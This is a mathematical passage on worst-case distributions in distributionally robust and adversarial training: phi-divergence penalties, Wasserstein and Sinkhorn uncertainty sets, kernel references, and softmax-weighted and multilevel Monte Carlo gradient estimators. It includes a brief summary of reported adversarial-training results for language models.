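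For the quadratic penalty, the best ratio is $(f-\mu)_+/\eta$, where the subscript replaces negative values with zero. The ratio averages to one when $\mathbb{E}_\nu[(f-\mu)_+]=\eta$. Here that means $(1-\mu)^2/2=0.1$, so $\mu=1-\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.553$. The density is zero where the loss is below 0.553 and rises linearly with the loss above that. Uniform noise would land in the zero-density part of the ball about 55 per cent of the time.

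If the divergence has a finite slope at zero, the worst-case distribution can have empty regions but need not. With the quadratic divergence, a large enough penalty weight $\eta$ restores full support. The density is positive everywhere, except possibly at the points of lowest loss, once $\eta$ is at least the average loss minus the lowest loss. That difference is 0.5 in this example.

The indicator penalty makes the divergence zero when the density ratio stays between 0 and $1/\alpha$, and infinite otherwise. With $\alpha=0.2$, the adversary can raise the density to five times the reference without penalty, so it puts all the mass on the fifth of the ball where the loss is highest. The value is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$, called *conditional value-at-risk* in finance. Here it equals 0.9 for every $\eta>0$, since multiplying zero or infinity by $\eta$ changes nothing.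 Wang and colleagues prove a consistency result for the other four penalties, under which the adversary's value approaches the highest loss as $\eta\to0$. The result excludes the indicator because its value stays at 0.9.

| Penalty, $\eta=0.1$ | Ratio at lowest loss | Highest density ratio | Share of ball empty | Mass in an atom | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KL | 0.00045 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.770 |
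| Reverse KL | 0.1 | about 2,200 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.770 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 4.47 | 0.553 | 0 | 0.851 | 0.752 |
| Indicator, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0 | 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.980 | 0.820 |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.905 |

The scores can't be used to rank the penalties, because one unit of divergence means something different in each row. The figures for KL and reverse KL are equal only because the loss values are uniform. Despite the equal figures, reverse KL leaves about 220 times as much density as KL at the lowest loss.

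One can also set a lower limit on the density directly. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, obtain conditional value-at-risk from the same indicator function and then vary its limits. For example, if the ratio of the adversary's density to the reference density must lie between 0.5 and 5, the adversary keeps half the reference density on eight ninths of the ball and puts five times the reference density on the remaining ninth. The value is an equal mixture of the ordinary average and a conditional value-at-risk. With only the lower limit, the value becomes a mixture of the average and the maximum, and the worst case is half uniform noise and half point attack.

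### Where reverse KL forms an atom

Reverse KL produced no atom in the table, although its $s_\infty$ is finite. Its best density ratio has the form

$$r(z)=\frac{\eta}{c-f(z)},\qquad c=\mu+\eta\ge M.$$

As $c$ falls towards $M$, the density ratio $\eta/(c-f)$ grows near the maximum loss. If the loss values are uniformly distributed, the average of $\eta/(M-f)$ is infinite, so the ratio averages to one for some $c$ above $M$. The adversary needs no atom because enough of the ball has a loss close to the maximum.

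Now let $f(z)=1-\|z\|^2$ on the unit ball in three dimensions, with a uniform reference. The distance $s$ from the centre has density $3s^2$, so that

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\frac{\eta}{M-f}\Big]=\eta\int_0^1\frac{3s^2}{s^2}\,ds=3\eta .$$

At $\eta=0.1$ this is 0.3, so even with the smallest possible $c$, the density holds 0.3 of the mass and the other 0.7 is at the centre. The expected loss is $0.7+0.2=0.9$, the divergence is $\log10-\tfrac23\approx1.636$ nats, and the score is about 0.736. The density remains positive over the whole ball, so a worst-case distribution can have full support and still put probability 0.7 on a single point.

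The atom disappears once $\eta\ge\tfrac13$. Whether there is an atom also depends on dimension. In one or two dimensions the integral diverges, so this loss never produces an atom, but for $d\ge3$ the density can hold at most $\eta\,d/(d-2)$ of the mass. With thousands of pixels this bound is barely more than $\eta$, so at $\eta=0.1$ nearly nine tenths of the mass would be in the atom. This is because most of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, where this loss is close to zero, and very little of it lies near the peak.

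Authors differ on whether to allow such a solution. Guan, Liang and Ma (2025), in *Random Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Phi-Divergence*, penalise any mass without a density at the limiting rate $s_\infty$ derived above. Nguyen and Westerhout assign every distribution without a density an infinite divergence. Under their convention no distribution attains the supremum in this example, just as none did when the unpenalised adversary had to keep a density. Their solution for squared Hellinger therefore requires a multiplier that makes the ratio average to one.

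*Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (2015) describes how, in such cases, densities that nearly attain the worst case cluster around a particular function, the "worst case localiser". This function is the worst-case density if one exists, but otherwise it may not be a density. An example is $0.1/\|z\|^2$, which integrates to 0.3 rather than 1 under the reference.

### The absolute-value and hinge examples

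Wang and colleagues' two remaining examples are $\phi(t)=|t-1|$ and $\phi(t)=(t-1)_+$. The first gives twice the total variation distance and the second gives the total variation distance, because the adversary adds as much mass in some places as it removes from others. An absolute-value penalty of weight $\eta$ is therefore the same as a hinge penalty of weight $2\eta$. Both functions have finite slopes at zero and at infinity.

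For the absolute value, Wang and colleagues set $\mu=M-\eta$ and give the density ratio as 1 where $f\ge M-2\eta$ and 0 elsewhere. With uniform loss values and $\eta=0.1$, this density equals the reference density on the fifth of the ball with the highest loss and is zero elsewhere, so it integrates to 0.2. For the hinge, the cut-off is $M-\eta$ and the density integrates to 0.1. Neither is a probability distribution, so both examples fail the condition of the theorem they are meant to illustrate, which requires the ratio to average to one.

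The multiplier is right, and so is their formula for the value, which gives $0.8+0.02=0.82$ for the absolute value. But the density omits the mass that belongs at the point of highest loss. There, $f-\mu=\eta$, so the adversary neither gains nor loses by adding any amount of mass. Putting the missing 0.8 at that point gives an expected loss of $0.18+0.8=0.98$. The adversary has removed 0.8 from the lower part of the ball and added 0.8 at the top, so the divergence is 1.6, the penalty is 0.16 and the score is 0.82, as the formula gives.

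Rescaling the published density to total one does not repair it. The rescaled density is five times the reference on the top fifth, with an expected loss of 0.9 and a divergence that is still 1.6. Its score is therefore 0.74, which is 0.08 below the score with the atom. For the hinge, the scores are 0.905 with the atom and 0.86 with the rescaled density.

The adversary can come as close to 0.82 as desired without an atom, by spreading the 0.8 evenly over losses between $1-w$ and 1. For $w$ up to 0.2, the penalty is unchanged and the score is $0.82-0.4w$, but no density reaches 0.82. The worst-case distribution has an atom if atoms are allowed and does not exist if they are forbidden. Either way, there is no absolutely continuous worst case, so the general claim is false for these two penalties.

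This failure is also more persistent than the one under reverse KL, where the atom depended on the shape of the peak. Under the absolute-value penalty, an atom appears whenever the loss varies by more than $2\eta$ over the ball (apart from a set of probability zero) and the points of highest loss have zero reference probability. If the loss varies by no more than $2\eta$, the adversary keeps the reference distribution. If the highest loss occurs on a plateau of positive probability, the extra mass can spread over the plateau with a density.

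### Popping and suppressing

Love and Bayraksan reached a similar classification from a different problem. Their adversary reweights a finite list of scenarios, with a fixed limit on the divergence from the nominal probabilities. A divergence can *pop* a scenario if it allows positive probability where the nominal probability is zero, and it can *suppress* one if it allows zero probability where the nominal probability is positive.

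Popping is the discrete counterpart of an atom because it too requires a finite $s_\infty$. Love and Bayraksan show that only the scenario with the highest loss can pop, and that its probability must be calculated as one minus the sum of the others. The same subtraction gives the mass missing from the absolute-value and hinge densities.

The condition on $s_0$ does not fully determine whether a divergence can suppress scenarios, because a budget can allow suppression where a penalty does not. Love and Bayraksan's test is whether $\phi(0)$ is finite. They therefore list KL, which has $\phi(0)=1$, among the divergences that can suppress, although it gives full support under a penalty with fixed $\eta>0$. Under a budget, the multiplier on the divergence constraint takes the place of $\eta$, and it falls to zero when the budget is large enough to be no restriction. Love and Bayraksan find that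 divergences with $s_0=-\infty$, such as KL, can suppress only then, and that all scenarios except the most costly vanish together. With a finite $s_0$, as for their "modified $\chi^2$" (a multiple of the quadratic penalty), scenarios tend to vanish one at a time, the least costly first, while the multiplier is still positive.

Love and Bayraksan's numerical example is a capacity-planning problem for two electricity generators. It has six scenarios, each observed once, so each has a nominal probability of one sixth. They choose budgets matching an approximate 95 per cent confidence region for the true distribution. The modified $\chi^2$ adversary gives the most costly scenario a probability of 0.635 and three others zero. The KL adversary gives the most costly scenario 0.721 and keeps those three at 0.005, 0.011 and 0.008. A KL adversary would need a budget of $\log6\approx1.79$ nats to put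 all the probability on one scenario. To show popping, they drop the observation of the most costly scenario and use reverse KL, which they call Burg entropy. That scenario's probability rises from zero in the nominal distribution to 0.627 in the worst case.

### What the plotted densities support

Wang and colleagues plot all five worst cases for their three-layer network on $[-5,5]$, replacing the uniform reference by $10^4$ grid points. With KL, the density is almost uniform at large $\eta$ and concentrates near $z=5$, where the loss is highest, as $\eta$ falls. The quadratic density also concentrates there, but at small $\eta$ it is nonzero on only a tiny part of the interval, and its peak grows more slowly. In the example with uniform loss values, the KL ratio peaks at about $1/\eta$ and the quadratic ratio at $\sqrt{2/\eta}$, so lowering $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the KL peak from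 10 to 100 but the quadratic peak only from 4.5 to 14. The share of the ball on which the quadratic density is nonzero shrinks from 45 to 14 per cent.

For the absolute value and hinge, they report equal weights on all occupied grid points and conclude that these penalties are too inflexible to represent a meaningful worst case. The equal weights result from the incomplete density formula. On a grid with $10^4$ evenly spaced loss values and $\eta=0.1$, the correct absolute-value solution would keep about 2,000 points at their reference weight of 0.0001 each and add about 0.8 to the best point.

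Their practical advice is to use entropic or quadratic regularisation. The correction strengthens this advice, because the absolute-value and hinge adversaries largely revert to the point attack that the penalty was meant to avoid. In their advice, KL and the quadratic penalty are nearly equal, with the quadratic more stable numerically at small $\eta$ but requiring a one-dimensional search for $\mu$. Both give absolutely continuous worst cases, but KL is better suited to defending against noise that can fall anywhere in the ball, because only KL guarantees that the adversary's distribution gives every region some weight, even if that weight is sometimes minute.

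## Choosing the reference distribution

Under a KL penalty with a finite loss, the tilted distribution has the same support as the reference distribution, so the reference determines which perturbations the adversary can use. If the reference is the coin-toss noise described earlier, the adversary can use only its $2^d$ points, whatever the penalty weight. If the reference puts all its mass on $x$, the adversary cannot perturb the input at all.

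Any choice of reference plan rules out some of the adversary's transport plans. In ordinary optimal transport, the starting and final distributions are both known, and their product can serve as a reference that rules out no plan. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2022) point out in *Regularization for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this fails for an adversary, because the final distribution is unknown and the reference plan has to be fixed in advance.

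### The observed data as the reference

Classical KL robust optimisation measures the divergence from the data distribution $\hat P$, so the adversary can only reweight the training inputs, giving $x_i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(f(x_i)/\eta)$. For three inputs with losses 1, 2 and 4, the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84 at $\eta=1$, and 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39 at $\eta=10$. As $\eta$ falls to zero, the adversary's value approaches the highest loss among the training inputs, even if the model does much worse on other inputs nearby. Wang and Xie (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets*, consider the restriction to training inputs too limiting for small samples, because new observations will often fall outside the training set.

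Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, combine this reweighting with point attacks. Their method, WARDEN, starts from an existing attack on a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words inside the model. The attack finds one perturbation for each harmful prompt, which gives one adversarial loss $L_i$. The adversary may then shift weight between the $n$ prompts, within a KL radius $r$ of equal weights and at a further price of $\kappa$ per nat. By duality the adversary's value is

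$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\!\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big\},$$

so $\lambda+\kappa$ plays the part of $\eta$. This is adversarial training with a KL divergence and a log of average exponentials, and yet every prompt keeps its point attack. Only its weight changes.

Adding the reweighting to otherwise identical training cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Mistral-7B from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent. On Llama-3-8B one variant reduced the rate to zero, but the model's score on harmless queries fell to 65 per cent. Zhang and colleagues evaluated on only 40 harmful requests, so some of the smaller gains, such as the drop from 6.25 to 4.5 per cent on Llama-3-8B, amount to roughly three fewer successful attacks out of 160. These results are evidence for emphasising hard examples but have no bearing on whether spreading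 a perturbation helps.

The KL divergence also ignores the distance between outcomes. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate this with the histogram of grey levels in a photograph taken by a device that loses contrast. The true image's histogram has a divergence of 5.05 from the observed one, while the histogram of a version too dark to make out has a divergence of only 2.33. Any KL ball around the observed histogram that contains the true one therefore also contains the dark one. A Wasserstein distance reverses the ranking, giving 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, because it treats neighbouring grey levels as similar, whereas KL compares probabilities only at the same level.

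Under a KL penalty, only the reference distribution determines which perturbations count as small. The uniform distribution on each perturbation ball does this crudely. The resulting worst-case distribution gives two points with equal loss the same density, even if one is next to $x$ and the other is at the edge of the ball, and it gives points just outside the ball zero density.

### Moving mass without spreading it

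A graded treatment of distance starts from a transport cost $c(x,z)$, such as $\|z-x\|^2$. The Wasserstein adversary has a budget $b$ for the average cost over all the data. With a multiplier $\lambda$ as the price of one unit of cost, each input's mass goes to a point that maximises

$$f(z)-\lambda\,c(x,z).$$

Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst-case distribution exists for $n$ data points, there is one with at most $n+1$ support points. In that distribution, the mass from each data point goes to a single point, except that the mass from one data point may split between two.

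Splitting an input's mass uses up budget that is too small to move the whole input. Suppose there is one input at 0, the transport cost is squared distance, the budget is 0.25, and the loss is 1 for $z\ge1$ and 0 elsewhere. Moving all the mass to 1 would need a budget of 1, so the adversary moves a quarter of it and leaves the rest, for an expected loss of 0.25. No plan does better, since the loss never exceeds $z^2$. In the infinity-Wasserstein limit, which is ordinary adversarial training, each input has its own budget, so $n$ points suffice.

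Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) report in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* that earlier proofs had shown a worst-case distribution needs at most $n+3$ points, and then $n+2$, but that no efficient way to compute one on $n+1$ points was known. They give an efficient method for losses that are the maximum of finitely many functions, each concave in $z$, by reducing the problem to how much of the budget each input receives. An adversary who must commit to a distribution before the trainer chooses the parameters may need more points, but under their assumptions never more than one plus the number of inputs plus the number of parameters.

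### A kernel over the whole space

Three years before they proposed the penalised objective, Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put an entropy term into the transport budget itself. The Sinkhorn distance is the least value of the average transport cost plus $\varepsilon$ times the relative entropy of the plan. Let $m$ be a base measure on the whole space, for instance ordinary volume. The adversary's constraint is

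$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_x}\Big[c(x,z)+\varepsilon\log\frac{q_x(z)}{m(z)}\Big]\le b .$$

With a multiplier $\lambda$ on this constraint, the problem splits by input, and for each $x$ the adversary maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_x}\big[f(z)-\lambda c(x,z)\big]-\lambda\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{q_x}\Big[\log\frac{q_x(z)}{m(z)}\Big].$$

This has the form of the KL-penalised problem, with $f-\lambda c$ as the loss, $\lambda\varepsilon$ as the penalty weight and $m$ as the reference. The earlier derivation therefore gives the solution at once:

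$$q_x^*(z)\ \propto\ m(z)\exp\!\Big(\frac{f(z)-\lambda c(x,z)}{\lambda\varepsilon}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{f(z)}{\lambda\varepsilon}\Big)\cdot m(z)\,e^{-c(x,z)/\varepsilon}.$$

The multiplier cancels from the cost term. What remains is a tilted distribution with penalty weight $\eta=\lambda\varepsilon$ and reference

$$\nu_x(z)\ \propto\ m(z)\,e^{-c(x,z)/\varepsilon},$$

a *kernel* centred on the input. If $m$ is volume and the cost is squared distance, the kernel is a Gaussian with variance $\varepsilon/2$ in every coordinate, and the worst-case density is positive on the whole space. If instead the cost is zero inside the perturbation ball and infinite outside, the kernel is the uniform distribution on the ball.

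The same substitution turns the constraint into a plain KL budget, $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,\nu_x)]\le\bar b$, where

$$\bar b=b+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\Big[\log\int e^{-c(x,z)/\varepsilon}\,dm(z)\Big].$$

If $\bar b$ is negative, no distribution satisfies the constraint. If it is zero, the adversary must use the kernel unchanged, and training minimises the average loss under Gaussian noise. The raw budget $b$ can therefore be misleading. For 32 by 32 colour images ($d=3072$), with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and volume as the base measure, $b$ must be at least about 85 for any distribution to satisfy the constraint. A Wasserstein budget of that size would let the adversary move every image by a Euclidean distance of 9.2.

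Azizian and colleagues cover both kinds of entropy term with one formula. They let the adversary pay $\eta$ per nat in the objective and $\varepsilon$ per nat in the constraint, with an arbitrary reference $\nu_x$, and show that the value is

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda b+(\eta+\lambda\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu_x}\exp\!\Big(\frac{f(z)-\lambda c(x,z)}{\eta+\lambda\varepsilon}\Big)\Big\}.$$

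When the budget is large enough that the constraint does not bind, $\lambda=0$ and the formula reduces to the average soft worst-case loss. Setting $\eta=0$ recovers the Sinkhorn value. The proof requires a convex, closed and bounded space and continuous loss and cost functions. In the Sinkhorn case, Wang and colleagues allow unbounded spaces and discontinuous losses.

For a Lipschitz loss and a suitable kernel, Azizian and colleagues show that having to spread out its mass leaves the adversary short of the Wasserstein value by at most a constant times $d\,\tau\log(1/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the total penalty per nat. Their proof replaces each destination of the Wasserstein adversary with a small ball of radius $\Delta$. This lowers the objective by at most $L\Delta$, where $L$ bounds its slope, and adds about $d\log(1/\Delta)$ nats. The best trade-off is $\Delta=\tau d/L$. The gap therefore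 goes to zero as $\tau$ does. A reference supported only on the observed data cannot have this property, because the adversary can never reach the points in between.

### Shift plus white noise

For a linear loss $f(z)=g\cdot z$ and a squared-distance cost, the Wasserstein adversary moves each input $x$ to the point $z$ that maximises $g\cdot z-\lambda\|z-x\|^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $z=x+g/(2\lambda)$. Byeon (2025) obtains the same shift for a maximum of several linear losses in *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls*. There, $g$ is the slope of the piece that gives the largest penalised value for that input. If two pieces tie, the mass at that input may split between the two resulting points.

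For the Sinkhorn adversary with volume as the base measure, completing the square gives

$$\frac{g\cdot z-\lambda\|z-x\|^2}{\lambda\varepsilon}=\text{constant}-\frac1\varepsilon\Big\|z-x-\frac{g}{2\lambda}\Big\|^2 .$$

The worst-case distribution is thus a Gaussian centred on the Wasserstein destination, $x+g/(2\lambda)$, with covariance $(\varepsilon/2)I$. One can sample from it by moving $x to that point and adding Gaussian noise whose distribution does not depend on $g$. The added noise is white noise, but the whole perturbation is not, because its mean is $g/(2\lambda)$ instead of zero.

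Suppose $d=3072$, $\|g\|=5$, $\lambda=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$. The shift has length 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate and a total length of about 5.5, eleven times that of the shift. But only movement along $g$ affects this loss, and in that direction the shift is five standard deviations. Noise alone moves an input at least that far along $g$ in about one of every 3.5 million draws, compared with half of all draws from the worst-case distribution.

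The noise does not affect the adversary's value either. At the same $\lambda$, both adversaries raise the expected loss by $\|g\|^2/(2\lambda)=2.5$, and the penalty on transport cost or divergence offsets half of that increase. A Sinkhorn adversary with effective budget $\bar b$ and a Wasserstein adversary with budget $\bar b$ both attain the average of $g\cdot x$ plus $\sqrt{\bar b}\,\|g\|$. Wang and colleagues note that Sinkhorn training with a linear loss is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the norm of $g$. A model whose loss is linear in the input therefore learns the same parameters whether it is trained against the density or the point attack.

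Curvature breaks this equivalence. If the loss also has a quadratic part with matrix of second derivatives $H$, the covariance becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(I-\frac{H}{2\lambda}\Big)^{-1}.$$

In a direction where the second derivative equals $\lambda$, the variance doubles. The noise is no longer white, because it is largest in the directions where the loss curves upwards most, and it now affects training. For linear regression with squared error, Wang and colleagues find that the Sinkhorn objective equals the Wasserstein objective plus a log-determinant term that depends on the model's parameters.

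Replacing the Gaussian kernel with a uniform ball makes little difference to the linear example in high dimension. When $d=3072$, the uniform distribution on a Euclidean ball of radius 5.54 has the same variance per coordinate as the Gaussian, 0.01. Tilting this uniform distribution with $\eta=\lambda\varepsilon=0.1$ shifts its mean by about 0.496, compared with 0.5 for the Gaussian. The shifts differ noticeably only when the tilt is strong enough to push the mean towards the edge of the ball.

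Wang and colleagues compare the Sinkhorn problem with a KL ball around the average of all the kernels. The ball also lets the adversary move mass between inputs, so it gives an upper bound on the Sinkhorn value. With the linear loss, the worst case in the ball is a mixture of the same shifted Gaussians, with input $x_i$ weighted in proportion to $\exp(g\cdot x_i/(\lambda\varepsilon))$. At $\lambda\varepsilon=0.1$, an input with a loss 0.2 higher than another gets 7.4 times its weight.

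### Two data points and a fixed prior

A base measure other than volume can encode prior knowledge. Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, use this to design controllers when only a few samples of the disturbance are available. They compare the Wasserstein and Sinkhorn worst cases for data at $(0.25,0.75)$ and $(0.75,0.25)$, with loss $\|z\|^2$, squared-distance cost and a standard Gaussian as the base measure. The Wasserstein worst case is supported on two points, while the Sinkhorn worst case is a continuous distribution that moves towards the standard Gaussian as $\varepsilon$ grows.

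We can compute the drift by hand at $\lambda=2$. The Wasserstein adversary doubles each input, so $(0.25,0.75)$ goes to $(0.5,1.5)$. The Sinkhorn adversary uses a Gaussian with mean $2x/(1+\varepsilon)$ and variance $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ in each coordinate:

| $\varepsilon$ | Centre for $x=(0.25,0.75)$ | Variance per coordinate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (Wasserstein) | (0.50, 1.50) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.45, 1.36) | 0.09 |
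| 1 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.50 |
| 10 | (0.05, 0.14) | 0.91 |

At $\varepsilon=1$, the shift due to the prior exactly cancels the shift due to the adversary, so the worst-case distribution is centred on the original input. Using volume as the base measure removes the prior's shift, and the density $q_x^*$ then always peaks at the point where the Wasserstein adversary would move the input for the same $\lambda$.

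Cescon and colleagues argue that every distribution in the Sinkhorn set has the same support as the base measure. But finite relative entropy ensures only that a distribution's support is no larger than the base measure's, as with the earlier uniform blocks. The worst-case distribution has the same support because of its exponential formula, which other distributions in the set need not follow.

They also suggest that the two-point worst case may be too pessimistic if the true disturbance is continuous, but replacing each point with a disc of radius 0.01 gives a continuous distribution with almost the same loss and transport cost. The entropy term discourages this distribution by penalising its concentration, since its KL divergence from the standard Gaussian is about 11 nats. This penalty weakens as $\varepsilon$ falls.

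A density matters more directly in hypothesis testing, which decides which of two distributions produced an observation. A robust test compares the densities of two worst-case distributions at that observation. Wang and Xie point out that with Wasserstein uncertainty sets, these distributions are supported only on the training samples, so the test is undefined at any new point unless one smooths them afterwards. With Sinkhorn uncertainty sets, the worst-case distributions have densities everywhere.

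### Continuous data can hide a point attack

The contrast between discrete and continuous worst cases depends on the data being a finite list. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, instead assume that the data distribution has a density, and they obtain continuous worst cases without an entropy term. They use Brenier's theorem, which Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) state in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*. If the starting distribution has a density, then for any target distribution some deterministic map transports one to the other with the least expected squared distance, provided both have finite second moments. The adversary can then choose a map $T$ instead of a distribution, and the best map sends each $x$ to a maximiser of $f(z)-\lambda\|z-x\|^2$.

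This shows that a worst case can be continuous without an entropy term. But each input still goes to one point, as in the earlier example where evenly spread data all shift to the right. One can tell the two kinds of adversary apart by drawing the perturbation of the same image twice, because a transport map returns the same result both times, while a tilted distribution returns two different ones.

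Even continuous data can produce a worst-case distribution with an atom. Let the data be uniform on $[-1,1]$, with $f(z)=-|z|$, squared-distance cost and $\lambda=1$. Inputs farther than 0.5 from the origin move 0.5 towards it, and all inputs between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ move to the origin, creating an atom that holds half the mass.

| Adversary | Mass of one input, $q_x$ | All perturbed inputs, $n$ data points | All perturbed inputs, data with a density |
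|---|---|---|---|
| KL around the data | Stays at $x$; its weight changes | $n$ reweighted points | Reweighted density |
| Wasserstein budget | One point; at most one input needs two | At most $n+1$ points | Density or atoms, depending on the loss |
| KL with uniform balls | Density on the ball | Density on the union of the balls | Density |
| KL with a Gaussian kernel | Density on the whole space | Density on the whole space | Density on the whole space |

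Cheng and colleagues want a map because an attack computed separately for each training input must be computed from scratch for a new one. They therefore also train a neural network to approximate the map, so that it can perturb inputs outside the training set.

### Losses that grow too fast

A kernel over the whole space lets the adversary move mass arbitrarily far, so a worst case may not exist. Wang and colleagues show that, for $\bar b>0$, the Sinkhorn value is finite only if some $\lambda$ makes the average of $\exp(f/(\lambda\varepsilon))$ under the kernel finite for almost every input. With a Gaussian kernel, the loss may grow quadratically if $\lambda$ is large enough to keep the matrix $I-H/(2\lambda)$ positive definite. A cubic loss violates the condition for every $\lambda$. The adversary can move a fraction $\beta/t^2$ of the mass a distance $t$, which adds at most $\beta/\varepsilon$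 nats however large $t$ is, while the expected loss rises by roughly $\beta t$, so the value is infinite for any positive $\bar b$.

The Wasserstein value is instead finite when the loss grows no faster than a multiple of the transport cost. Even then, the adversary may be unable to attain it. Byeon describes cases with cost $\|z-x\|$ in which the adversary approaches the supremum only by sending a vanishing fraction of the mass ever farther away. For example, with one input at 0 and the loss $\max(0,z-1)$, moving a fraction $\delta$ of the mass by $b/\delta$ gives an expected loss of $b-\delta$, which approaches $b$ as $\delta \to 0$ but never reaches it.

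The entropy term fixes this example. With the kernel proportional to $e^{-|z|/\varepsilon}$, a tilted distribution exists for every $\lambda>1$. As $\lambda$ falls from infinity to 1, the tilted distribution's divergence from the kernel rises from zero to infinity, so for any positive budget, some $\lambda$ makes the divergence equal to the budget.

The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network classifier grows at most linearly in the input. A Gaussian kernel therefore gives a worst-case distribution for every $\lambda>0$, but a kernel that decays exponentially with distance does so only if $\lambda$ is above the steepest slope of the loss far from the data.

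## Computing the distribution and training against it

The formula for the tilted distribution contains an average over the perturbation ball, and for a neural network with many inputs nobody can compute that average exactly. The simplest approximation samples random points from the reference distribution and uses the model's losses at those points.

### Weighting random perturbations

For a training input $x$, one training step runs as follows.

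1. Draw $m$ perturbed inputs $z_1,\dots,z_m$ from the reference distribution $\nu_x$.
2. Compute the losses $f_\theta(z_1),\dots,f_\theta(z_m)$.
3. Give each draw the weight $w_i=e^{f_\theta(z_i)/\eta}\big/\sum_j e^{f_\theta(z_j)/\eta}$.
4. Average the gradients $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(z_i)$ with these weights, and move $\theta$ a small step against the average.

The weights in step 3 are the *softmax* of the losses divided by $\eta$. Wang and colleagues note that they solve the adversary's problem exactly when $m$ equally likely points replace the continuous reference. The value of that smaller problem is

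$$\hat\psi_m=\eta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{f_\theta(z_i)/\eta}\Big),$$

and differentiating it with respect to $\theta$ gives exactly the weighted average in step 4. The weights also change with $\theta$, but they already maximise the penalised objective, so a small change in them has no first-order effect.

Suppose four draws have losses 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2:

| Loss | Weight at $\eta=0.5$ | Weight at $\eta=0.1$ |
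|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0.419 | 0.727 |
| 0.9 | 0.343 | 0.268 |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.0002 |

The plain average of the losses is 0.65, while $\hat\psi_4$ is 0.742 at $\eta=0.5$ and 0.893 at $\eta=0.1$. In code, one subtracts the largest loss from every loss before taking exponentials, then adds it back to $\hat\psi_m$. This leaves the weights unchanged and prevents overflow, which in single precision occurs once a loss exceeds about $88\eta$.

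With a single draw, the weight is 1 for any $\eta$, so the procedure is ordinary training on random noise. When $m$ is fixed and $\eta$ is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the worst of the $m$ draws, which may be far less harmful than the worst point in the ball.

### Why the estimate of $\psi$ is too low

The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

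$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\psi_m]\ \le\ \eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[e^{f/\eta}\big]=\psi .$$

For large $m$, the shortfall is about $\eta\chi^2/(2m)$, where $r$ is the density ratio of the tilted distribution to the reference and $\chi^2$ is the average of $(r-1)^2$ under the reference. If the losses are uniform on $[0,1]$ under the reference and $\eta=0.1$, then $\psi\approx0.770$ and $\chi^2\approx4$. The estimate from a single draw averages 0.5, which is 0.27 too low, but with 128 draws the shortfall is about 0.0016.

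Concavity also implies that $\hat\psi$ for the whole sample is never lower than the average of $\hat\psi$ for any two equal halves that make it up. At $\eta=0.1$, splitting the losses above into (1.0, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.2) gives 0.962 and 0.436, which average 0.699, whereas all four together give 0.893.

### The plain and multilevel estimators

A larger sample reduces the bias but requires more computation at every step. Wang and colleagues set a maximum sample size of $2^L$ and compare two ways of estimating the gradient. Their plain estimator, SG, draws $2^L$ perturbations of a randomly chosen input and applies the four steps above.

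Their multilevel estimator, RT-MLMC (randomised truncation multilevel Monte Carlo), has the same expected value at a much lower average cost. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be $\hat\psi$ for $2^\ell$ draws minus the average of $\hat\psi$ for the two halves. Each half is itself a random sample of $2^{\ell-1}$ draws, so the expectations telescope:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\psi_{2^L}]=\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\ell].$$

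The estimator picks one level $\ell$ between 0 and $L$ with probability $p_\ell$ proportional to $2^{-\ell}$. It computes the gradient of only that level's term and divides it by $p_\ell$ to compensate for the terms it skipped. Level 0 is the first term, the loss at a single draw.

In their image experiments, Wang and colleagues set $L=7$. The plain estimator would need 128 draws for every gradient, whereas the multilevel one needs four on average. In half of its steps, the multilevel estimator uses a single random perturbation, as noise training does. About one step in 255 uses all 128 draws, and the estimator multiplies the resulting correction by 255. These corrections make the gradient noisier, although the bound on its second moment grows only in proportion to $L+1$ when the weights are exact.

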